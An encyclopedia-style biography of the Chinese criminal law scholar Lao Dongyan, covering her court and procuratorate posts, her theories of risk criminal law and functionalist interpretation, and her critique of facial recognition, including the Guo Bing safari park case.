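# Lao Dongyan: criminal law scholar and critic of surveillance in China

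## Education, university posts and work inside the courts

Lao Dongyan (劳东燕, born 1974) is a Chinese criminal law scholar who has made her career at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Other criminal lawyers know her mainly for her work on how criminal law should respond to the dangers of modern technology and industry, while a much wider public in China knows her as a critic. Since 2019 she has argued against the spread of facial recognition, questioned whether some local governments' Covid-19 measures were lawful, and commented on draft legislation, much of it on Weibo, a large Chinese microblogging platform.

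Facial recognition is an unusual subject for a criminal lawyer, because civil law and data protection law mostly govern whether a company may photograph a customer's face and keep the image. Lao traced her interest in it to a coffee machine at her school, according to *Lao Dongyan*, an entry in the online reference work of China Digital Times, a website that follows Chinese censorship. She recalled in a December 2020 interview that the machine had started offering discounts in 2019 to people who paid with facial data. In October 2019 she published an essay against plans to use facial recognition at security checks in the Beijing subway, and readers shared it widely.

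One of the main themes of Lao's academic work is criminal law in the "risk society", the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a society preoccupied with dangers that its own technology and industry produce. Work on that theme leads to the question of who gains from a technology and who bears its dangers. Lao addressed this question in *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析* (2022), an article on the judgment in China's first civil suit over facial recognition. She wrote that the case deserved attention because it concerned how the law should fairly divide the benefits and risks of technology.

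### Doctorate, Tsinghua and research abroad

Lao received her doctorate in law from Peking University in 2004 and later joined the law faculty at Tsinghua. Little has been published about her early career. The China Digital Times entry omits her first degree, dissertation topic and supervisor, and the University of Toronto's biography, published when she was a visitor there, starts with her Tsinghua professorship. Neither gives the dates of her promotions. She was a full professor by 2022, since the author's note to the facial recognition article gives her that title.

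She also did research in Germany, the United States and Japan, though again neither biography gives dates or host institutions. The German connection matters most for understanding her work. Lao told the University of Toronto that criminal law research in China is mainly influenced by the German tradition, which concentrates on building theory from inside the legal system. That tradition produces criminal law doctrine, the ordered system of concepts lawyers use to decide whether conduct is a crime. In its standard German form, a lawyer asks first whether the conduct fits the statutory definition of an offence, then whether anything justified it (self-defence, for instance), and only then whether the person deserves blame. In her theoretical writing, Lao works within this system and also asks how far purposes such as crime prevention should reshape it.

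### The Haidian District Court

From October 2017 to September 2018 Lao was a vice president of the Haidian District Court in Beijing. District courts are the lowest of China's four levels of court and are the first to hear most ordinary cases. The court was local to her, since Peking University and Tsinghua both have their campuses in Haidian, in north-west Beijing.

Professional judges at the Haidian court may hear cases alongside people's assessors, lay members of the public who take part in trials. Cao (2018), in *Hearings a step closer to dream*, published during Lao's year at the court, recorded the recollections of one assessor, Ma Zhonglan, then 67. Ma had become an assessor in 1994 on the recommendation of the publishing company that employed her, but gave the role little time until she retired. Lao also came to the court from another career, but she took a senior post as a vice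 president. A vice president is a judge who helps the president run the court, so the job is partly management. The University of Toronto biography does not specify which divisions she oversaw or whether she heard cases, so it would be unwise to attribute any particular judgment to her.

### The Supreme People's Procuratorate

Lao's second post was at the Supreme People's Procuratorate, where she served as a deputy director in one of the departments from July 2020 to June 2021. Procuratorates are the Chinese state bodies that prosecute crimes and supervise the legality of proceedings. The Supreme People's Procuratorate is the national body, and it heads a hierarchy that runs down to the districts.

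The procuratorate's role is wider than that of a prosecution service in most countries. The police generally need its approval to place a suspect under formal arrest, and it later decides whether to bring the case to court. *找不同!看看最高检报告里的这些“第一次”* (Peng, 2020), a newspaper-style guide to that year's official report on procuratorial work, lists the procuratorate's other functions: petitions against decisions in criminal, civil and administrative cases, lawsuits in the public interest, and formal objections to unlawful acts during litigation.

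In 2025 procuratorates approved the arrest of 664,000 people, 11.7 per cent fewer than the year before, and prosecuted 1.404 million, 13.9 per cent fewer, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026), its annual report to the national legislature. Procuratorates handled 3.467 million cases of all kinds. The national office took 8,151 of them, about one in 425, so most of its influence must come from the guidance it gives to lower offices. The same report commits procuratorates to the "absolute leadership" of the Communist Party, so a professor who takes a post there joins a body that does not regard itself as politically independent.

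Peng reports that early in the Covid-19 outbreak, in the months before Lao arrived, the authorities opened many investigations for endangering public safety by dangerous means, an offence that in its gravest form carries the death penalty. Prosecutors reclassified the great majority as obstructing the prevention of infectious disease, which carries at most seven years in prison. In minor pandemic cases they refused to approve the arrest of 576 people and decided not to prosecute 117. The national office also published 55 model cases in ten weekly batches, starting on 11 February 2020, to show local prosecutors how to draw these distinctions and to warn the public. Peng is relaying the institution's own account of its restraint, and a defence lawyer might describe it differently. But prosecutors did have a real choice between the two charges, and a specialist in criminal law doctrine can help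 with such choices.

Lao was emerging as a public critic during her year at the procuratorate. She gave the December 2020 interview about facial recognition in the middle of that year, so any limits the post placed on her did not keep her from speaking on the subject.

### Judicial interpretations

Lao also helped draft "quite a few" judicial interpretations, according to the University of Toronto biography. These are general rules issued by the Supreme People's Court or the Supreme People's Procuratorate on how to apply a law. They are written in numbered articles, like legislation, and courts across the country must follow them. Unlike precedents in English or American courts, they need not arise from a dispute.

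The 2020 gazette that the Supreme People's Procuratorate (2023) put online in English opens with two examples, both issued jointly with the Court. One concerns organised cheating in examinations. The criminal code punishes people who organise cheating in state examinations "prescribed by law", and does so more heavily where the circumstances are "serious"; the interpretation specifies which examinations count and what makes circumstances serious. The other is a reply on whether a procuratorate must publish a notice before it attaches a public-interest claim to a criminal prosecution.

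Only the two national bodies may make such rules; the Legislation Law, in what was then its Article 104, forbids other courts and procuratorates to do so. Provincial high courts have nevertheless long issued guidance for the courts beneath them, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog on China's highest court. In 2018 the senior legal scholar Li Buyun wrote to the legislature's legal affairs commission to question whether that guidance was valid. The Supreme People's Court also selects "guiding cases" for judges to consult, but research suggests that judges rarely cite them, and they carry far less weight than the interpretations.

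Under the legality principle, the state may punish people only for conduct that a law had already defined as a crime. But when a statute says little more than "serious", much of the definition is left to interpretations, and one of the two bodies that write them also prosecutes. Scholars who join the drafting bring a view from outside the institution, which is one reason their influence matters.

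### What a scholar on a temporary post can decide

A temporary posting of this kind is called *guazhi* in Chinese. Courts have long used it to give their officials practical experience in lower-level offices while they keep their original positions. A 2011 document from the Ministry of Education and the Communist Party's Central Political-Legal Committee, which oversees the justice system, laid the basis for exchanges with law schools, and the two bodies renewed the policy in October 2018. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Bridging Chinese academia & "the system" (updated)* (2018), the scheme meets a real need because Chinese legal academics usually go straight into teaching and may propose reforms without knowing the institutions that would have to carry them out. Postings last one or two years. Lao's biography calls only the procuratorate post temporary, but her twelve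 months at the Haidian court fit the same pattern.

The most detailed public account of the terms covers the Supreme People's Court, and the procuratorate's terms may differ. Scholars at the court had to be under 55, have their university's recommendation and meet political as well as scholarly requirements. They committed to two years, working at least two days a week or 100 hours a year. They served as deputy division chiefs or the equivalent, and the standing committee of the national legislature confirmed their appointments. They could sit as judges and take part in deciding cases.

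A visiting scholar can help shape general rules by researching a draft interpretation, bringing in foreign experience and arguing for a wording, but a standing committee of senior officials within the Court or the Procuratorate decides whether to adopt it. How much a visitor achieves below that level seems to depend on temperament and time. One person familiar with the scheme told the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor that the best of these scholars do influence senior leaders and bring new ideas into a bureaucratic system. Another thought that part-time scholars would contribute little because they never adapt to how the institution works. Another question raised on the blog was whether professors could drop their jargon when they visited local courts.

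It also noted that the great majority of the scholars at the Supreme People's Court had been men, so Lao was probably unusual in the scheme as a whole. Her own influence is hard to gauge because there is no public record of which interpretations she worked on or how many hours she served, so nobody outside the two institutions can trace her contribution to a particular rule. The posts do show that she had seen the justice system from within, as a manager in a trial court and as an official in the top prosecuting office, before and during the years in which she criticised the state in public.

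### Toronto and the publication record

Lao was then a visiting professor at the University of Toronto's Centre for Criminology and Sociolegal Studies until August 2024. Her faculty contact was Markus Dubber, a law professor. She gave the university three reasons for coming. After years of public comment, she wanted to return to her "primary identity as a scholar in criminal law theories". She also hoped to study criminal law with methods from outside the legal system, especially social theory, as a change from the German-influenced style she had worked in. Finally, she wanted to be better qualified to teach criminology, which Tsinghua's law school might ask her to do. The last reason suggests that she expected to go back.

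According to the centre's profile page, the University of Toronto's *Dongyan Lao*, Lao had published four books and more than 90 articles by the time of the visit. Nineteen of the articles, roughly a fifth, had appeared in four journals that the profile ranks as the most authoritative for law in China. These are *China Legal Science*, the *Chinese Journal of Law*, the *Peking University Law Journal* and *Social Sciences in China*, a general journal that also publishes legal scholarship.

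According to the profile, colleagues also regard her as "the most representative scholar" on criminal law in the risk society, and her work is very highly cited, but the page gives no citation figures. Universities usually base visitors' profiles on information the visitors supply. The centre's welcome notice repeats much of this text almost word for word, so the two pages amount to one source. Readers can check the publication counts against the journals, but the claim about her standing among colleagues is a judgment that probably came from her or her home faculty.

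Lao is probably still a professor at Tsinghua. Commentary on her work described her as one in December 2025, more than a year after her Toronto visit ended. This is good evidence that she returned to her post, but it does not come from the university, and no Tsinghua staff listing from 2026 is available to confirm it.

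## Criminal law theory: risk, prevention and the limits of punishment

Lao made her name as a theorist with *Public Policy and the Criminal Law of the Risk Society*, published in Social Sciences in China in 2007. Two years earlier, another Chinese journal had carried an interview with the German criminal lawyer Urs Kindhäuser and an article on much the same theme, but they drew little response. Nan Lianwei, then a master's student in Beijing, wrote in *Critique and Reflection on Risk Criminal Law Theory* (2012) that interest grew after Lao's article. Papers appeared in large numbers from 2008, most of them favourable. In 2011 an amendment to the criminal code made dangerous driving an offence, which supporters could cite as a sign that the legislature agreed with them. Lan Jian's *Investigacao sobre a legislacao penal na perspectiva da sociedade de risco* (2024) also credits Lao's article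 with starting the discussion.

### From punishing harm to preventing it

Ulrich Beck's *Risk Society* (1986) starts from a contrast between two kinds of danger. A factory fire or a car crash happens at a certain place and time and hurts certain people, so insurers can price the risk and courts can decide who was at fault. In Beck's account, nobody can confine dangers like radiation or the build-up of toxins in food and water to a certain place or time, insure against them, or assign responsibility for them under the existing rules of causation and fault. These dangers also come from the same industrial technologies that create wealth.

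Causation and fault are what trouble a criminal lawyer here. Traditional criminal law mostly applies after someone has suffered harm, and punishment depends on who caused it and whether that person deserves blame. If several factories release a chemical that raises cancer rates across a province twenty years later, punishment comes too late to protect anyone. The prosecutor cannot show which factory caused which illness, and perhaps no manager foresaw the harm. A legislature that wants criminal law to help in such a case has to punish the release itself, without waiting for harm.

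Nan lists seven effects of this pressure that Lao identified: an earlier threshold for conviction, a wider notion of conduct, broader and more varied liability, changes in the elements of an offence, new rules on causation, more legal fictions and presumptions, and statutory factors that adjust the sentence. In Nan's summary, Lao presented them as what happens when public policy "invades" traditional criminal law. That wording reads more like a diagnosis than a recommendation, but both supporters and opponents of "risk criminal law", the programme of rebuilding criminal law around the control of risk, have treated the article as its founding text.

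Crimes of endangerment show the change most clearly. For a "concrete" endangerment offence, the prosecutor must prove that the conduct put someone in danger on that occasion. For an "abstract" one, proof of the conduct is enough, because the legislature has already decided that conduct of this type is dangerous. Drunk driving is an abstract endangerment offence, so a drunk driver who gets home along an empty road is still guilty. Yu Runzhi (2025) notes that Chinese lawyers usually tell the two types apart by checking whether the statute mentions danger. Yu considers this too formal and would ask how far the danger had gone beyond anyone's control.

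An abstract offence also removes most of the difficulty over causation, because there is no injury to trace back to the defendant. Criminal law has traditionally punished negligence when it leads to harm, but an offence of negligent endangerment would cover carelessness that hurt nobody. A statute can also weaken or remove the need to prove the mental element, meaning what the defendant knew or intended. It can presume knowledge from certain facts and leave the defendant to rebut the presumption, or go further and impose strict liability, which requires neither intention nor negligence.

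All this restricts freedom. People who take risks but injure nobody have usually committed no crime under an ordinary harm offence, but they may be guilty of an abstract endangerment offence, for which the absence of harm is no defence. In *A New Path for Regulating Abstract Endangerment Offences*, Lan Xueyou accepts that such offences are useful, partly because they make causation easier to prove, and describes their spread through counter-terrorism, medicine, the environment, public transport, cybersecurity and finance. But he warns that a legislature that adds them blindly will reduce people's freedom to act. He proposes treating collective interests such as public order only as a means of protecting individuals, and asking whether each offence is suitable, necessary and proportionate to that end.

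He Ronggong (2017), in *The Expansion of Preventive Criminal Law and Its Limits*, describes the same trend on a larger scale. He writes that preventive provisions in China have grown from scattered articles into whole types of legislation, and that "order and security" is a purpose vague enough to blur the limits of criminal law. He thinks further growth is inevitable and looks for limits in the constitution and in the old rule that punishment is a last resort. Chen Xiaoming (2009), in *The Criminal Law Response to Risk Society*, proposed a special law of risk to fill the gaps in traditional criminal law. He supported the project but thought it carried enormous risks of its own. Dividing the law this way would work only if legislators reserved the special rules for special dangers, and the range of fields into which endangerment offences have spread suggests that they do not.

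Lao does not treat every risk as a reason to punish. In her 2022 article on the facial recognition judgment, she wrote that Chinese criminal law forbids implanting gene-edited or cloned embryos because the danger cannot be estimated and is hard to reverse, but allows automated driving because the benefits outweigh risks that people can largely control.

### The dispute over Beck

The main attack on risk criminal law came in 2011. In *"Risk Criminal Law" and the Risks of Criminal Law*, Chen Xingliang conceded that it would be unacceptable for criminal law to do nothing about a risk society, but found it equally unacceptable for the law to expand so far that it violated the legality principle or the principle of culpability, under which the state may punish only people who are to blame. Liu Yanhong was harsher and called the theory hostile to the rule of law.

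In an article published the same year on the "risk society" and criminal law theory, Zhang Mingkai interpreted the programme as calling for more offences, including negligent endangerment; a view of wrongdoing based on conduct rather than its result; and strict liability. He rejected all three. He also challenged the sociological premise, arguing that a "risk society" may be a product of culture or government rather than the real state of society, and gave seven grounds for thinking that man-made risks had not increased.

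Nan thought these critics had missed the weak point. Zhang's case against Beck rested partly on views that Beck had raised only to answer them, and denying that the risk society exists means refuting a large body of sociology in a few pages. Nan argued instead that the criminal lawyers on both sides had not understood what Beck meant by risk. His main evidence was a passage in Lao's 2007 article that covers computer viruses, nuclear radiation, traffic accidents, genetically modified food, pollution and rising crime rates. Traffic accidents are the sort of bounded, insurable event that Beck contrasted with the risks he had in mind, and crime rates fit his concept even less. Later authors copied the passage and attributed it to Beck and the British sociologist Anthony Giddens.

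Nan argued that nobody had shown that ordinary accidents had become so much worse that traditional criminal law could no longer cope with them. Instead of proving this, the theorists invoked Beck and applied a justification based on nuclear catastrophe to road traffic and mining. Criminal law is also a poor tool against the catastrophic risks themselves. Governments license and build nuclear plants, so no endangerment offence will apply to them. The law cannot ban a pollutant until scientists have listed it and set a permitted level, and anything below that level is lawful. Nan even suspected that severe punishment after a disaster might calm the public enough for the building to continue.

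Hu Yantao reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Theoretical Dislocation of Risk Criminal Law*. The dangers that criminal law fights are man-made and lie in the future, like Beck's risks. But Beck's risks are mostly lawful and bring benefits as well as losses, so a legislature cannot simply prohibit them. The looser usage continues despite both critics' objections. Lan Jian's 2024 account counts earthquakes, tsunamis and El Niño among the signs of a risk society, although these are natural events rather than the man-made risks Beck described.

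Nan is right that the list in the 2007 article mixes two kinds of danger, which makes the case for new doctrines look stronger than it is. Lao has not published a point-by-point rebuttal, but her later work makes different arguments. In *The Alienation of Justifiable Defense in China and the Function of Criminal Law System* (2018), she described a risk society simply as one of high uncertainty, in which the function of criminal law is to keep people's expectations of one another's conduct stable. That claim does not depend on whether a car crash is a risk in Beck's sense. By 2022 she was asking who creates a technological risk, who profits from it and who has to bear it, which are questions much closer to Beck's own. Neither argument provides the evidence about ordinary accidents that Nan had asked for. The 2007 article has still held up well as a description, since Chinese legislators later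 adopted changes of the type it listed.

Chen Xingliang's worry about broken limits would remain even if everyone agreed about Beck, so it needs a separate answer. Lao gives one in her second theme.

### How policy enters a statute

Functionalism in criminal law is the view that lawyers should interpret rules and concepts in light of their purposes, including crime prevention. The University of Toronto profile describes Lao's work on it as an attempt to bring "general prevention" into the reading of statutes and to rebuild the doctrinal system to match. General prevention is the effect of punishment on the public rather than on the person punished.

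The background is German criminal law theory. In the late nineteenth century, Franz von Liszt separated criminal policy, which aims to reduce crime, from criminal law, which protects the individual against the state. In the twentieth century, Claus Roxin proposed building policy aims into the categories of the doctrinal system, and his followers spoke of crossing the "Liszt gap". Zou Bingjian, in *Crossing the Liszt Gap*, calls this slogan a misunderstanding. He argues that the real gap protects the legality principle and should not be crossed, and that Roxin had the more modest aim of giving the elements of crime a content drawn from values. Zou wants a system that accepts guidance from policy and can also restrain it.

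In *Judicial Activism and the Functionalism Theory of Statutory Interpretation in Criminal Law* (2016), Lao argued that once policy has a place in the system of criminal law, the interpretation of individual provisions has to change as well. Functional interpretation, as she describes it, looks to the purpose of the provision, considers the substance of the conduct as well as its outward form, responds to changes in society, and takes account of the consequences of a ruling. Judges can then apply a code written before online fraud existed to online fraud without waiting for an amendment, which is what she means by active judging.

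She returned to the method in *Methods and Positions of Functionalist Criminal Law Interpretation* (2018) and to the wider structure in *Criminal Policy and the Functionalist System of Criminal Law* (2020). In the 2022 article, Lao borrows a practical test for consequences from the American legal scholar Ward Farnsworth. The judge supposes that one side has won and imagines how the parties, and everyone else in their position, would behave once they heard of the ruling. If the likely result is bad, the judge reconsiders the ruling.

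A method like this could become pure cost-benefit reasoning, in which a large enough public gain outweighs any defendant's interests. Lao discussed the weighing of legally protected interests in another 2016 article. She cited it in 2022 for the point that some interests are beyond calculation, and that a judge who treats important personal rights as freely tradable will come into conflict with the constitution.

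Functional readings need not favour the prosecution, either. The best example is Lao's 2018 article on self-defence, in which she wrote that Chinese courts had read nearly every requirement of the defence against the defender, until it was far narrower in court than in the code. She attributed this to judges seeing their job as settling a dispute rather than declaring which side had acted lawfully, not to a shortage of doctrine. A court that wants to settle matters has a reason to give something to both the defender and the injured attacker, whereas a court that wants people to know when they may fight back has to acquit a defender who was in the right. Here attention to the function of criminal law leads to fewer convictions, which partly answers those who regard the theory as a licence to punish.

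### A hosting company and its customer

Article 287-2 of the Criminal Law punishes people who give technical support, such as internet access, server hosting, online storage or data transmission, to others they know are using information networks to commit crimes. The circumstances must also be "serious". Lao discussed the provision in 2022 when she attacked the idea that technology is neutral. She wrote that supplying a technology with both lawful and criminal uses can become unlawful once the supplier knows of the crime or intends to help. The general rules on complicity may also make the supplier an accomplice in the customer's offence, or even a principal.

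Take a company that rents server space to ten thousand customers at a standard price. One of them runs a fake investment site.

Read literally, the text covers even an ordinary service, because it names server hosting and makes no exception for standard terms. Guilt then depends on the word "knowing". A company knows if the manager in charge has read a victim's complaint and believed it, and it is then guilty if the circumstances are serious, even if it did no more for the fraudster than for anyone else. If nobody opened the complaints, the company did not know and is not guilty, even if it had arranged for them to go unread.

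Lao's method, applied to the same company, starts from the purpose of the article, which is presumably to deprive online crime of the services it depends on while leaving lawful hosting alone. The next step is to consider the consequences of a ruling. If the court acquits a company that ignored a detailed complaint, other hosts will learn to leave their complaints unread. But a conviction based merely on the company's awareness that a few of its ten thousand customers must be criminals would force hosts to inspect everybody's data or turn away anyone who looked doubtful, which would harm lawful users.

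A functional reading would therefore require knowledge of a particular customer and a particular crime, and would let the court infer it from facts such as a police notice that the company received and ignored. The terms of the service would also be evidence of what the company knew. Standard terms and a standard price suggest that it noticed nothing unusual, unless it also moved the site to a new address after each complaint, which suggests that it did. Once the company has a specific and credible warning, charging everyone the same price is not enough to make its service neutral.

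The statute still limits the courts. A court may infer knowledge from evidence, but it may not replace "knowing" with "ought to have known", however much fraud that would prevent, because that would create an offence of negligence that the legislature did not enact. Within this limit, judges can disagree widely about when to infer knowledge. A judge who cares most about the victims of fraud will infer it from weaker evidence than one who cares most about the privacy of the other 9,999 customers, and both could claim to be following the purpose of the article.

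### How much the wording can hold

Chinese scholars had debated this boundary for years as a dispute between "formal" and "substantive" interpretation. Roughly, a formalist asks first whether the words of the statute cover the conduct, and stops if they do not. A substantive interpreter reads the words in light of whether the conduct deserves punishment. In *The Dispute between Formalism and Substantivism in Criminal Law Interpretation* (2013), Lao criticised both camps for using their basic terms loosely, misreading and sometimes inventing their opponents' views, and not always following their own principles. She had particular doubts about the substantive side's reasoning. In her view, both camps relied on value judgments, and their real disagreement was over the basic task of criminal justice under the rule of law. Three years later she nevertheless made substantive interpretation one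 of the four features of her own theory.

Scholars divided differently in that contest than in the dispute over Beck. Lao named Zhang Mingkai and Liu Yanhong among the leaders of the substantive side, and both rejected risk criminal law. So a lawyer can accept purposive interpretation without accepting the risk theory, and Nan's criticism of the 2007 article does little to undermine Lao's functionalism.

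Lao's 2016 article argues that a functionalist system of criminal law, being built on purposes, requires interpretation guided by purposes. Chen Qin (2022), in *Doctrinal Reflections on Criminal Policy in Individual Cases*, objects that this does not follow. On Chen Qin's account, German functionalists let policy shape the general categories of criminal law, then expect judges to apply those categories without consulting policy again. A judge who reaches an absurd result should treat it as a sign of a mistake in the doctrinal analysis and recheck that analysis. This approach gives defendants more certainty, but it assumes that the categories are good enough to decide cases their creators never imagined. That assumption is most doubtful in cases involving new technology.

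Zhou Guangquan's (2023) article on "creative" interpretation of the criminal law is closer to the practice of the courts. He finds that judges faced with new kinds of online property crime have begun to stretch statutes. He considers much of this reasonable, but in a minority of rulings the court reasons by analogy, convicting because the conduct resembles a crime even though the statute's wording does not cover it. The legality principle forbids this. Zhou adds that some gaps in a code are deliberate, and a judge who fills one overrules a choice of the legislature. If no method of interpretation yields an offence, the court must acquit and wait for a new law.

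Functionalists can accept nearly all of this. *Restructuring the Relationship between Legislation and the Judiciary in the Criminal Law System* (2024) puts courts at the centre of the system and defends functional interpretation, but it also holds that an interpretation may not go beyond the wording of the provision and must respect the structure of the legislation as a whole. Because courts cannot repair everything within these limits, criticism of bad statutes is still worthwhile. Lao likewise wrote in 2022 that the legality principle leaves considerable room for active judging in criminal law.

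In the same article, however, she wrote that no clear line separates interpreting law from developing it. She was discussing legal method in general, and the remark is harmless in a civil case, but in criminal law the legality principle forbids judges to cross that line. If judges use a provision's purpose to help decide what its words mean, the words cannot fully limit how far they pursue that purpose. How well the words protect a defendant then depends on the drafting. The hosting company can build a defense on a word like "knowing", but "serious" gives it very little protection, so it depends on judicial interpretations of that term.

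## The case against facial recognition

Facial recognition software measures the face in an image and compares the result with stored measurements. A one-to-one comparison checks that people are who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. A one-to-many search checks a face against a whole database, so it can identify passers-by who may not know that a camera is there. Lao had encountered a mild use of the technology at her school's coffee machine. She began to write against facial recognition later in 2019, after Beijing's subway announced that it would scan everyone who entered a station.

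### The subway essay

Zhan Minghui, director of the Beijing Rail Traffic Control Center, presented the plan in a speech on managing subway crowds, according to China Daily's *Beijing subway to use facial recognition technology* (2019). Cameras would scan passengers and sort them into different security channels. A "passenger credit system" would support the sorting, and people on a white list would get through faster. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that the plan was a response to long rush-hour queues and arguments between commuters and staff over slow checks.

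In reply, Lao published a long essay on WeChat, a messaging app on which users can also post articles, on 31 October 2019. Her central argument was that a few people in the government control, in practice, everyone's personal data in China, including facial data. She wrote that the government also controls any data that a company or other institution controls, according to a summary by the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, an Indian think tank. She added that the people who run the government have selfish desires and weaknesses like anybody else, and that the public cannot know what they will do with the data.

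Lao feared that criminals might get hold of poorly stored data, but she was more afraid that officials might misuse it. In extracts in Boing Boing's *Chinese law professor's social media denunciation of facial recognition* (2019), she said she could not guess whether she would lose her job, property, freedom or life if officials did so.

The argument depends on its first step, which goes further than the evidence if it is meant to cover all company data. It is clearly true of some businesses. Lee and Zhou (2025) report in *FRT Regulation in China* that a number of local governments have made hotels scan guests' faces with systems connected to the police database. For a shop that keeps its own records, the claim is about what officials could obtain if they asked. Lao's conclusion still holds on this weaker reading, because the danger comes from officials' access to the data, regardless of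 who owns the server.

She also saw no natural end to the checks. The subway authorities had started by inspecting bags, had gone on to search bodies and now wanted to scan faces, so they could demand genes or fingerprints next. The China Project's *Backlash against facial recognition in Beijing* lists her more practical objections: the authorities had not consulted the public or explained how the screening would work, and they had too little evidence that it would make travel more efficient. Lao asked the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, to review whether the measure was legitimate and to consider legislation.

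According to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, Lao wrote on Weibo in January 2022 that the authorities had shelved the plan because of public opposition, then quietly introduced facial recognition at five Beijing stations. She expected it to spread to the whole network soon.

### The dispute in Lao's own compound

In March 2020 posters appeared in the lifts of the Beijing compound where Lao lived, with a request that every resident download an app and submit face data for a new entry system. Lao posted her research on the risks in a residents' chat group of more than 200 people, then in another of nearly 500. Until then, the residents had mostly complained that the managers wanted details of their property certificates. The fullest account in English is the technology news site TechNode's summary of a profile in the Chinese magazine *Renwu*.

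On 15 March Lao sent a legal opinion to the property manager and the neighbourhood committee. A few days later a local official invited her to a meeting with both, where the others seemed most concerned about their legal risk. She told them that putting up a notice is not the same as getting consent, and that criminal law treats collecting personal data without consent as illegal acquisition. She then asked who would keep the data and how they would protect it.

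They told her the property company could store the face data on its own network, pass it to a local government service centre, or give it to the police. Many residents had submitted their data before anyone had decided where it would go. This supports the subway essay's central argument better than anything in the essay itself, because the people running the system treated a private company and the police as interchangeable places to store the data.

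Lao also doubted that property managers had any incentive to protect the data. She expected breaches where security was weakest, which is more likely to be at a housing compound than at a ministry.

By the end of the meeting, the officials had proposed letting residents who did not want to submit their faces enter with a key card or phone app, or by registering their identity documents. Lao had won an alternative for those who objected, but the face scanners stayed. Most residents could not have done the same. According to the South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition data leaks are rampant in China*, she had legal knowledge and resources that most people lack.

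### Guo Bing v. Hangzhou Safari Park

Three days before the subway essay appeared, another law professor, Guo Bing, had sued over facial recognition. He had bought an annual pass for two to Hangzhou Safari Park in April 2019 for 1,360 yuan. He gave the park his and his wife's names and identity numbers, and the park took their photographs and fingerprints. In July the park texted pass holders asking them to activate facial recognition. In October it switched off the fingerprint gates and told customers who had not registered their faces that they could not enter in the normal way.

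In November 2020 the Fuyang District People's Court awarded Guo 1,038 yuan (678 for his loss under the contract and 360 for travel) and ordered the park to delete his facial data, including the photographs. Both sides appealed. In April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the award and ordered the park to delete the fingerprints as well. The provincial high court refused to reopen the case. According to Asia Times (2019), Guo had said he was suing to fight the abuse of facial recognition, not for compensation.

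Lee and Zhou note that state television and the Supreme People's Court presented the case as one of ten benchmark cases of 2021. In her 2022 article in *Global Law Review*, a Chinese law journal, Lao welcomed the orders to delete but called it a landmark case without a landmark judgment. She thought the courts had settled a dispute between two parties and avoided the general question that had made the public care about it. She had criticised courts for doing the same in self-defence cases.

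### Six objections to the judgments

Both courts treated the case as a contract dispute between equals and found that the park had broken the contract by changing the terms of entry without Guo's agreement. Lao objected that the courts had recognised no right to one's own biometric information, meaning data about the body that identifies a person and is very hard to change. She derived such a right from several laws. Consumer law gives customers a right to the protection of their personal information, and the criminal code lists the theft and sale of such information among crimes against the person. The Civil Code covers personal information in the same chapter as privacy. If the right exists, taking someone's facial data without consent is a civil wrong whatever the contract says. The appeal court came close to this view when it found that the park had planned to use the photographs beyond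 their original purpose and had put Guo's personal interests at risk. But it held the park liable only for breach of contract.

Her second objection concerned informed consent, which a person gives freely after learning the purpose, method, scope and risks of the collection. The courts found that Guo had consented to fingerprinting because the park displayed a clear notice and he bought the pass, gave his prints and used them to enter several times. Lao replied that this proved only that he had complied. The Cybersecurity Law already required operators to state the purpose, method and scope of collection. The park's notices and texts did not meet this requirement, and they mentioned no risks.

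The courts added that Guo had a choice, because he could have bought a single ticket for 220 yuan. But seven single tickets cost more than the annual pass, so they were a poor substitute for frequent visitors. Lao also rejected the idea that pass holders got a discount in return for their biometric data. A pass belongs to a named person, so the park may check who is using it, but she thought the park should accept any reliable proof of identity.

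Guo also asked the courts to declare the facial recognition notice invalid. They refused because he had never accepted the notice, so it was not part of his contract and he had no direct legal interest in it. Together, the two rulings make such notices very hard to challenge, because going along with one counts as consent and a customer who refuses has no standing.

The courts ordered deletion but rejected Guo's request for a third party to witness it. A customer cannot inspect a company's servers or backups, so Lao thought a right to deletion without verification existed only on paper.

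She put most weight on the necessity principle, which lets a business collect personal data only if its service cannot work without it. The district court found biometric checks necessary because they identified pass holders and let them in faster, and the appeal court found them necessary because they were accurate and convenient. Lao pointed out that staff could compare a pass with an identity card. If a faster queue is enough to make facial recognition necessary, the principle excludes no use of it. The courts had also relied on Guo's consent to find the checks necessary, although the law lists necessity and consent as separate requirements.

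Her fifth objection was that the appeal court said biometric information needed stricter protection but did not provide it. The court's requirements for consent and necessity were as low as those it might have applied to a phone number. Lao listed the special dangers it should have considered, among them discrimination, manipulation and a society in which everyone can always be watched.

Finally, the courts assumed that the park had kept the data safely because Guo could not prove otherwise. Lao would have put the burden of proof on the park, because the law requires it to protect the data and only the park knows what it has done to comply.

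Lao's objection about consent is her strongest, because it relies on a statute that bound the park in 2019. The strict definition of necessity comes from a national standard that was only a recommendation, so the courts had more freedom on that point than she acknowledges. Her least convincing criticism is that the courts ignored the direction of reform. The legislature published a draft of the Personal Information Protection Law in October 2020, a month before the first ruling, but the park could not have followed that draft in 2019.

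### Is technology neutral?

Lao rejected as false the idea of technological neutrality, which holds that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its use can be judged. Defenders of facial recognition often make this argument by comparing technology to a kitchen knife, which can cut vegetables or kill, depending on who holds it. Lao argued that people develop a technology for a purpose, and that which purposes seem worth pursuing depends largely on money. The developers and their clients build in their own priorities, while the people the technology will affect have no part in the design.

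Companies profit from facial recognition and governments gain control and administrative efficiency, while the public, whose faces are scanned, bears most of the risk. Lao thought the belief that technology is neutral also did practical harm, because it keeps public attention away from the development stage. By the time the harm is visible, the technology is widespread and the best time to intervene has passed.

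Lao also borrowed an idea from the economist W. Brian Arthur, that technology is in some sense alive and creates itself. But if technology develops by itself, its developers have less influence over it than the rest of her argument assumes. Someone who considers technology neutral could add that the same matching software can unlock a phone or track a dissident. Lao can accept that and still maintain that a system for sorting subway passengers reflects a choice about whom to trust, which someone made before any cameras were installed.

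She distinguished three legal responses to a new technology. The law can ban it, as with gene-edited embryos; permit it under rules, as with self-driving cars; or prohibit it in principle but allow exceptions. She favored the third for facial recognition, and her model was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which treats biometric data this way. Under this approach, the subway would have to show that it qualified for an exception before it scanned anyone, whereas if the law merely regulated the technology, the subway could go ahead once it had followed the procedure.

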